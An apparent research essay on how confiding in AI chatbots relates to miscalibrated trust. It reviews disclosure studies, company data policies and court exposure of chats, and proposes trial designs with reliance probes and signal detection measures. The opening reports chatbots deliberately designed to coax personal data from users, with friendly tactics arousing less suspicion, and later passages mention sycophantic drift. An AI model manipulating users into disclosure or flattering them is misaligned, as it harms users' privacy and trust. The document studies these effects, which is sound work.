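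*AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (King's College London, 2025) reports that all three types of chatbot designed to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than an ordinary chatbot did, up to 12.5 times as much. More than 90% of the people who talked to the extracting chatbots disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of those offered an optional form in exchange for a more personalised chat.

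The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected more data than the reciprocal one, although the university's press release calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective. The reciprocal chatbot aroused less suspicion. People rated the other two as riskier and felt they asked for too much, and one participant felt "interrogated". Many protected themselves by lying. Of 40 people whose false details the researchers could verify, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot and only four to a reciprocal one. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, although it collected far more data from them.

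People therefore noticed blunt attempts to extract their data but were much less wary of friendly ones. This is unusually direct evidence of poor calibration, because the researchers knew what each chatbot was trying to do. Its relevance to companion apps is limited, though. Participants were in a university study, which gave them some reason to feel safe, and they most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. They also had only one short conversation, so the experiment can't show whether weeks of confiding would make them even less wary.

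### Telling users that a chat will not be kept

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) asked 127 Americans to have two short chats with a chatbot, one day apart. One chat was about loneliness and relationships, and the other was about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and to the rest as a companion that would.

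People were more comfortable disclosing emotional subjects to the stranger (5.98 out of 7) than to the companion (5.53), but the difference appeared only among those who had the emotional conversation first. People did not report being more honest with the stranger, and they did not write significantly more. The stranger's promise to forget may also have worked for reasons other than privacy, since the stranger said forgetting would keep it free of judgement.

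The researchers still recorded the supposedly forgotten conversations to fix technical problems and count words, although they did not read them. Participants could not have learned this from the chat. Similarly, a commercial chatbot may be unable to recall a conversation that its company still has. From May to September 2025, a court order in The New York Times's copyright case required OpenAI to keep even conversations that users had deleted. Users who trusted the delete button during those months would have been wrong, even if OpenAI had intended to delete their conversations.

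### What companies do with conversations

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 documents from six American companies. The table shows the companies' policies as of May 2025, updated for a change Anthropic announced that August.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently, judging by a notice in its chatbot | Indefinitely |
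| Anthropic | Yes, previously only if users opted in | Five years, or 30 days if users opt out of training |
| Google | Yes | 18 months, or three years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Meta | Yes | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Yes, after removing identifying details | Not indefinitely |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely |

All six also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. A user's knowledge of these policies can quickly go out of date. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude for mental health because of Anthropic's "better data privacy protections". Someone who formed that view before Anthropic changed its policy might not know that it now trains on users' chats unless they opt out.

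In December 2025, Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI to target ads in most countries, although it said it would exclude subjects such as health and sexual orientation.

People may read the conversations too, as Google and OpenAI disclosed in their policies in 2025. In September 2026, the journalist Joseph Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* described leaked OpenAI documents showing that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve the company's models. Hundreds of contractors were reportedly involved (Constantin, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The conversations were anonymised, but OpenAI acknowledged that some sensitive information might remain visible (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, 2026).

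Removing a user's name may not make her anonymous if she has described her marriage in detail for a month. King and colleagues cite 2025 reporting in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the reporters identified at least one user.

Conversations can also become public by accident, or by court order even when the company tries to keep them private. In 2025, OpenAI removed a feature that had let search engines index chats that users had shared with others. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 American court cases in two years that used chatbot histories. In December 2026, a judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a mass shooting in Canada. OpenAI had tried to keep them confidential, according to *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT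 records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026).

Companion apps are harder to assess because King and colleagues did not study them. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million, partly because it had not established a legal basis for processing users' data.

### Ignorance or a knowing trade

Some users are mistaken about the privacy of what they tell a chatbot. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Seven thought that health regulations such as HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, covered their conversations. Such regulations generally don't apply. Seventeen admitted they had only a vague idea of how companies might store or use what they disclosed. The sample is too small to show how common these errors are,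 but users who confide in a chatbot because they think the law treats it like a doctor trust it too much.

Others seem to know the risk and accept it. One person in the same interviews said that "the benefits outweigh the risks". The American survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they disagreed that their chats would stay private, yet many discussed their health, finances or mental health with ChatGPT. This is consistent with users knowingly accepting the risk, but the respondents who discussed their mental health may have been the ones who believed their chats were private, which an average would not show.

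Companies can point out that users agreed to the terms. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had consented to policies that disclosed the sharing of prompts with third parties. The following month, two other users alleged in a proposed class action that OpenAI had misled them about human review of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Whatever the courts decide, agreeing to terms is poor evidence that a user knows what they contain. King and colleagues had to read six OpenAI documents to establish what the company did with chats.

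A user can also misjudge the risk and still make the right choice. Suppose that, on the same scale, confiding has a benefit of 50 to her and exposure would do 10,000 in harm. If she thinks the chance of exposure is 0.1%, she expects a harm of 10, so she confides. If the chance is really 0.3%, the expected harm is 30, which is three times her estimate but still less than the benefit. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is 100 and she should have kept quiet.

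Nobody knows how likely an ordinary user's chats are to become public. Twelve court cases among hundreds of millions of users suggest that public exposure in court is rare, although journalists will have missed some cases. Some respondents in the Elon University poll who did not trust AI's privacy at all may be too pessimistic about the risk of exposure in court. Most large companies, however, store chats and train on them by default. A user who believes that her chats are never kept or used is wrong unless she has chosen a service or setting that prevents it.

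Researchers could test whether users confide out of ignorance or knowingly accept the risk by asking them what they think their provider does with their data, then telling a random half the facts. If the informed users disclose less afterwards, especially those who had been wrong, ignorance was part of the reason they confided. If they disclose as much as before, they may have already accepted the risk. In a small student study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), students used a chatbot with privacy tools. Afterwards, seven expressed concern or uncertainty about what happens to their data, including two who had not mentioned it before. But the study did not measure whether they confided less.

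A warning might also make people cautious just by reminding them of privacy. To rule this out, researchers could give the other half a reminder that contains no new facts. They would also need to separate acceptance from resignation, since someone who thinks the company already has everything may keep confiding without considering it a good trade. To do this, they could offer both groups an equally good chatbot that stores nothing and ask how much quality or money they would give up for it. The offer alone would not be enough, because neither users who had knowingly traded privacy for a better confidant nor those who had felt they had no choice would have a reason to refuse it. Someone who would give up a lot for privacy was probably not content with the original trade.

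## Study designs that would detect miscalibrated trust

To detect overtrust, researchers have to know what a chatbot told a user, whether it was right, and whether the user accepted it. They also have to check this repeatedly as the relationship develops. The most common ways of studying chatbot users leave out at least one of these steps.

### What the usual measures miss

A trust questionnaire doesn't measure the assistant's reliability, and its scores only weakly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often participants followed an AI's recommendations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on the right answers.

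Ratings can make people look better calibrated than they are. In the second experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students got no feedback. When asked how often their assistant was wrong, they gave a rating of 3.0 out of 7 if it had been right four times and 4.0 if it had been wrong four times. They had apparently noticed some difference, but both assistants were equally persuasive on the last question.

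Well-being scales measure trust calibration even less directly. In the UK trial, relationship-seeking chatbots raised self-reported reliance, but Kirk and colleagues detected no effect on emotional or social health. The trial could still have missed harm to a small share of users. If bad advice lowered the well-being of one user in 100 by two standard deviations, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which is within the trial's margin of error of about 0.05. The four outcomes in Fang and colleagues' trial, which include loneliness and emotional dependence, also don't measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

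A single session can exaggerate some effects and miss others, and either could happen with trust. The UK participants at first found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. One conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on whether people thought AI systems in general are conscious, but a month of conversations made them more inclined to think so.

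### A four-week trial

A better trial would randomly assign volunteers to talk to the same assistant for 15 minutes every weekday, either about their own lives or about practical subjects such as cooking and home repairs. Prompts in the personal group would invite gradually deeper disclosure. Random assignment prevents researchers from mistaking the effects of loneliness or a trusting personality for those of confiding, and equal talking time prevents the same mistake with familiarity. Practical subjects are a better comparison than the UK trial's political debates because both groups would receive advice they could use.

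The assigned subject won't determine how much people reveal, so the researchers should measure disclosure directly. They should both count disclosures and ask people how intimate the conversations felt, since the two measures diverged in *Tailored to you*. They should still compare the groups as assigned, because sorting people by how much they chose to reveal would bring back the personality differences that randomisation removed. If only half of the personal group confided, though, this comparison would show roughly half the effect of confiding.

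The researchers would also randomise the assistant's accuracy. Half of each group would use a version that answers 90% of checkable questions correctly, and the other half a version that answers 60% correctly. Without this step, it would be hard to tell whether users who accepted more advice had learned that the assistant was accurate or had come to overtrust it. Well-calibrated users should rely more on the more accurate version. If confiding makes people less sensitive to errors, the difference in reliance between the two versions would be smaller in the personal group.

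The researchers would tell all participants the right answers to the same few questions, because participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could tell good assistants from bad ones only with feedback. They would also script the assistant's answers to the checkable questions. Otherwise, users' disclosures could make the assistant more sycophantic, and therefore less accurate, for the personal group.

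Researchers would measure the main outcome with reliance probes, which are questions with known answers, by recording whether participants accept the assistant's advice on each one. Participants would answer one set before the first conversation, another after two weeks and another after four. The first set provides a baseline, so that researchers don't mistake an existing difference for a change. The second shows whether reliance rises early and then levels off, which a single test at the end would miss. Each set should appear equally often at each stage, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a harder final set for a loss of judgement.

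Some probes would concern personal matters and others unrelated facts. The unrelated ones, like the paperclip task in *Tailored to you*, could detect only trust that has spread beyond the topics of the conversations. Personal probes still need a right answer, so they could ask how much notice a tenant must give before moving out, but not "Should I leave him?"

Another group would have one conversation and then only answer the probes. This would show how much people's answers change because they have practised the questions or read news about AI. The UK researchers had a similar group but did not assign people to it at random.

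After the last set of probes, all participants would answer more probes with an unfamiliar assistant that has a different name and manner. This keeps researchers from mistaking a general rise in trust in AI for an effect of the relationship with one assistant. The table shows how they could interpret the possible results.

| Where acceptance of wrong advice rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Personal group only, on personal questions | Confiding causes overtrust on the subjects discussed |
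| Personal group only, on all questions | Confiding causes overtrust that spreads to other subjects |
| Both groups that talk daily | Familiarity |
| Every group, including the one with a single conversation | Practice or outside events |
| With the unfamiliar assistant too | Greater trust in AI generally |

### Judgement and readiness to accept

Suppose that after four weeks of personal conversation, users accept 90% of right advice, up from 80%, and 65% of wrong advice, up from 40%. They might have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, or more willing to take advice of either kind. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. It assumes that advice varies in how convincing it seems, that right advice seems more convincing on average, and that a user accepts any advice that seems convincing enough to pass a threshold.

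Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to people who receive AI recommendations. They call accepting right advice a hit and accepting wrong advice a false alarm. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the two standard formulas, also given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The result, *d′*, measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong, and it is zero if she accepts both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures her threshold for accepting advice, and it is negative if she tends to accept advice and positive if she tends to reject it.

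At the start of the example, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so *d′* is 1.10 and *c* is −0.29. After four weeks, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.65) is 0.385, so *d′* is 0.90 and *c* is −0.83. Users have become slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, but mainly they accept advice more readily. If only *c* had changed, they would have accepted 61% of the wrong advice, so greater readiness explains about 21 points of the 25-point rise in wrong advice accepted.

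The remedy depends on how users' trust is miscalibrated. Users who accept advice too readily might benefit from seeing how often the assistant is wrong, while those who can't tell good advice from bad need a way to check it.

Even the small fall in *d′* could be misleading. If every user's *d′* had stayed at 1.10, but their thresholds had gone from identical to having a standard deviation of 0.7, the pooled answers would still have given a *d′* of about 0.90. Calculating *d′* for each person avoids this, but can be impossible with few probes, because a user who accepts all five wrong answers has a false-alarm rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognise AI teammates, corrects for this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of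 questions, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

Berger and colleagues show that accepting more advice improves people's decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose the questions in the example have two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the question right. The change in acceptance would then raise users' final accuracy from 78% to 84.5% if the assistant is right 90% of the time, but lower it from 70% to 62.5% if the assistant is right half the time. It raises accuracy whenever the assistant is right more than about 71% of the time.

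That threshold applies only if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If accepting wrong advice did five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the assistant would have to be right about 93% of the time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. It also argues against scoring people only on the errors they catch, because someone who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

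### Relying on the assistant and on oneself

A user who accepts advice may have believed the same thing already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer each question before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They calculate two scores:

Relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong answers followed by right advice

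Relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right answers followed by wrong advice

Both scores leave out questions on which the user and the AI agreed from the start, because her final answers to those questions don't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

Suppose users in the example would get 70% of the two-option questions right on their own. Their own answers would then match 70 of every 100 pieces of right advice. At the start they accept 80, so they change their minds in 10 of the 30 disagreements, for a relative AI reliance of 33%. Their own answers would also match 30 of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, and they accept 40. They therefore give up 10 of their 70 right answers and keep 60, for a relative self-reliance of 86%.

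| Measure | At the start | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 65% |
| Ability to tell them apart (*d′*) | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.29 | −0.83 |
| Relative AI reliance | 33% | 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | 86% | 50% |

The criterion of −0.29 at the start suggests that users were already inclined to accept advice, but they already agreed with much of the advice they accepted. The relative scores show that when they initially disagreed with the assistant, they usually kept their own answers. For those disagreements alone, the criterion falls from 0.75 at the start to −0.22 after four weeks, so users go from resisting the assistant's corrections to leaning slightly towards accepting them.

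The starting figures are realistic for simple AI recommendations. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. The advice was usually a label or a probability. People in Jones and colleagues' experiments deferred much more often to assistants that could argue with them.

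The relative scores alone can't separate a user's ability to judge advice from their willingness to accept it. A user who becomes more willing to accept all advice will score higher on AI reliance and lower on self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports this pattern among people whose AI explained its advice with examples. A single combined score can hide this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. A trial should therefore report the relative scores together with *d′* and *c*.

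Asking people to answer before they see any advice may also make them think harder than they would at home. Researchers can reduce this by collecting those first answers in a separate, earlier survey, as Jones and colleagues did.

### How many people a trial needs

A change as large as the one in the example would be easy to detect. With one wrong-advice probe per person, about 60 people per group would give researchers an 80% chance of distinguishing 40% acceptance from 65%. A realistic difference between people who confide and people who discuss cooking could be much smaller. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates, the number needed in each group is approximately:

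*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 45% from 50%, a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, requires 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group in *Tailored to you*, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but not 0.1.

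More probes per person would help, but with diminishing returns, because someone who accepts wrong advice once is more likely to accept it again. If each person's responses had a correlation of 0.2, using ten wrong-advice probes would reduce the required sample to about 440 people per group, and no number of probes would reduce it below about 310.

In the four-week trial, each assistant should be right on the probes as often as its assigned accuracy implies. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but they chose the 16 reviews in their experiment so that it was wrong about half of them. This gave them more information about how people respond to wrong advice, which is what reveals overtrust. But a user who relied on the AI as much as its usual accuracy deserved would have relied on it too much in the experiment. With matched accuracy, the 90% version would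 need 100 probes to produce ten wrong answers. The researchers could spread these over ordinary sessions or accept fewer wrong answers from each person.

The most informative comparison, whether confiding changes the gap between the accurate and inaccurate assistants, needs the most participants. With ten wrong answers per person, it would take about 3,500 people to detect a five-point change in that gap, about four times the 870 needed to detect a five-point difference between personal and practical conversation. A group with only one conversation would add another 870 people, and if a tenth of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,900. That is a large trial, but Kirk and colleagues recruited 3,534 people for their two studies.

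A smaller trial could still be useful if its researchers stated how large an effect it could rule out. With 60 people per group and one wrong answer shown to each person, a null result would be evidence against a 25-point rise in overtrust but very weak evidence against a five-point rise.

### Planting errors after people have confided

The trial requires researchers to give people wrong answers on purpose. This was relatively easy to justify in the study by Jones and colleagues. Their consent form said that the study involved some deception, and participants later received the right answer to every question. The questions were about subjects such as billiard balls, so believing a wrong answer for half an hour was unlikely to harm participants.

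After four weeks of personal conversation, the same procedure could hurt someone. A woman who had told the assistant about her illness might act on a false answer about her tablets before the researchers corrected it. She might also feel betrayed to learn that the assistant had been instructed to mislead her. When the UK trial ended, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, which suggests that many would take such a deception seriously.

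Planting errors only in answers to harmless questions, such as when a bridge opened, is the safest choice, but it makes the trial less informative. A participant may accept a wrong date because she doesn't care about it, but check an answer about her medicine much more carefully. She may also have come to overtrust the assistant only about her marriage, which questions about bridges would not detect. Finding no increase in overtrust on harmless questions would therefore not rule out an increase on personal or medical ones, where it matters most.

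A compromise is to ask about facts related to the user's disclosures but useless for any decision. For example, the chatbot could give someone who has talked about her marriage a wrong answer about how long a well-known study of married couples lasted. This would test whether her trust extends to factual claims about marriage, but not whether she would follow bad advice about her own marriage.

To test more serious topics without planting errors, researchers could record the mistakes the assistant makes on its own. They would have to check its answers quickly and correct dangerous ones at once, which would limit how long they could observe what users did with them. They also couldn't choose which users received wrong answers, so a group that asked harder questions would see more mistakes.

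Telling participants after every probe that the assistant was wrong would protect them from false beliefs, but it would probably also make them trust the assistant less in the next set. Waiting until the end of the month would give cleaner results but leave those beliefs uncorrected for weeks. Correcting harmless errors at the end of each session would be a reasonable compromise, provided every group received the same corrections.

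Participants should know from the start that the assistant will sometimes be wrong. This warning may lower trust, but it would affect all groups equally and wouldn't necessarily make participants too cautious to study. Jones and colleagues warned people that their adviser might be wrong, and 79% of the final disagreements in their first experiment still ended in the assistants' favor. The researchers could also pay everyone the full bonus regardless of their answers and let people delete their conversations after learning the trial's purpose, as Akbulut and colleagues did. People in crisis should not take part in a trial that plants errors, even though they may be among the users most at risk from overtrust.

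### Testing both directions of cause

Researchers can't randomly assign people to confide in a companion app for years. They can, however, survey the same people repeatedly and test whether disclosure predicts later trust, or trust predicts later disclosure. This is called a cross-lagged panel analysis, and it fits two equations together:

trust next time = *a* × trust now + *b* × disclosure now

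disclosure next time = *e* × disclosure now + *f* × trust now

If *b* is positive, people who disclose more than others with the same current trust tend to have higher trust at the next survey. If *f* is positive, trust likewise predicts later disclosure. Both can be positive at once. Because people differ permanently in how trusting and open they are, better versions test whether each person trusts the chatbot more than usual after disclosing more than usual.

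Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied a different pair of variables, AI companionship and loneliness, and tested whether each predicts the other. They surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions.

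Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, isolation and chatbot use each predicted more of the other later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

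A study of self-disclosure and trust could easily find that disclosure predicts a single trust rating but not acceptance of wrong answers. Without reliance probes in every survey, the study would show how users' trust changed but not whether it became better or worse calibrated.

The interval between surveys matters too. If confiding raises trust within a week and trust then levels off, surveys four months apart could miss the change. Events can also affect both confiding and reliance. A woman who falls ill may start confiding in a chatbot and, because she is tired, stop checking its answers. A panel analysis could then suggest that confiding made her rely on it. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as breakups and moves for this reason, but researchers can adjust only for what they measure. A panel can show which causal direction is more plausible, and a randomised trial could then test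 it.

### Benchmarks, simulated users and chat logs

Developers often can't wait months for a trial before releasing a model. A benchmark, which gives models a fixed set of test prompts, takes hours and can identify behaviour that might encourage overtrust. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on 100 prompts and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Tests of sycophancy and factual accuracy can show whether a new model agrees too readily or makes more errors than the old one.

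These results cover only the assistant's accuracy, but users might respond to a less accurate model by trusting it less. Most benchmarks also score one reply at a time, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that this can miss risks that build up over many conversations. For example, one sympathetic reply to a complaint about a friend may be harmless, but a hundred replies that encourage the user to withdraw from friends may do harm.

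Simulated users can reveal some of these gradual problems. A developer can have one language model play a woman who confides in the assistant over 30 sessions, then check whether the assistant remembers her medicines correctly and whether it starts to agree with her mistakes. The developer could run thousands of these simulations without harming anyone, even if the assistant gave dangerous advice. The simulations could also show which kinds of questions produce the most errors, which would help researchers choose probes for a human trial.

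Wrong advice has no consequences for a user simulated by a language model. If simulated users accept advice more often in the thirtieth session, the cause may be their instructions or the way the model imitates people in its training data. They may also reject wrong advice because the model can produce the right answer itself. Before using them to measure trust, researchers would have to run the human trial that the simulation is supposed to replace. The trial would have to show that simulated and real users accept right and wrong answers at the same rates, and that these rates change in the same way over several weeks.

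A more direct way to study actual users is to search their conversations with classifiers, which can find people who say they trust only the assistant or who ask it to make every decision. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of donated companion-app chats, openly available models could satisfactorily detect 12 of the 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance. A company could use such classifiers to check whether these behaviours become more common after an update.

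These behaviours would make poor alarms for individual users. At least one of them appeared in 63% of the 114 conversations, but the researchers found visible signs of harm in only 10.5%. About 72 conversations would therefore have triggered an alarm, and at least 60 of those showed no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on patterns that recur or combine instead of isolated messages, which should reduce false alarms.

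Classifiers also can't be used to determine whether a user's trust is too high, because they don't measure whether the advice was right. Adding fact-checking would help a little, because researchers could identify users who received wrong answers to checkable questions. They still wouldn't know what those users believed or did.

With users' consent, chatbot companies could take a random sample of checkable answers from the conversations they already have, ask each user a day later whether they had believed the answer and what they had done with it, and then tell them the right answer. Repeating this over several months would measure both the chatbot's reliability and users' reliance on it in ordinary use, without planting any errors. Dangerous mistakes would have to be corrected immediately, and people who agreed to take part might be more careful than those who refused. The companies would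 also need to let outside researchers check the results, since a company has an interest in finding that its users trust its chatbot the right amount.
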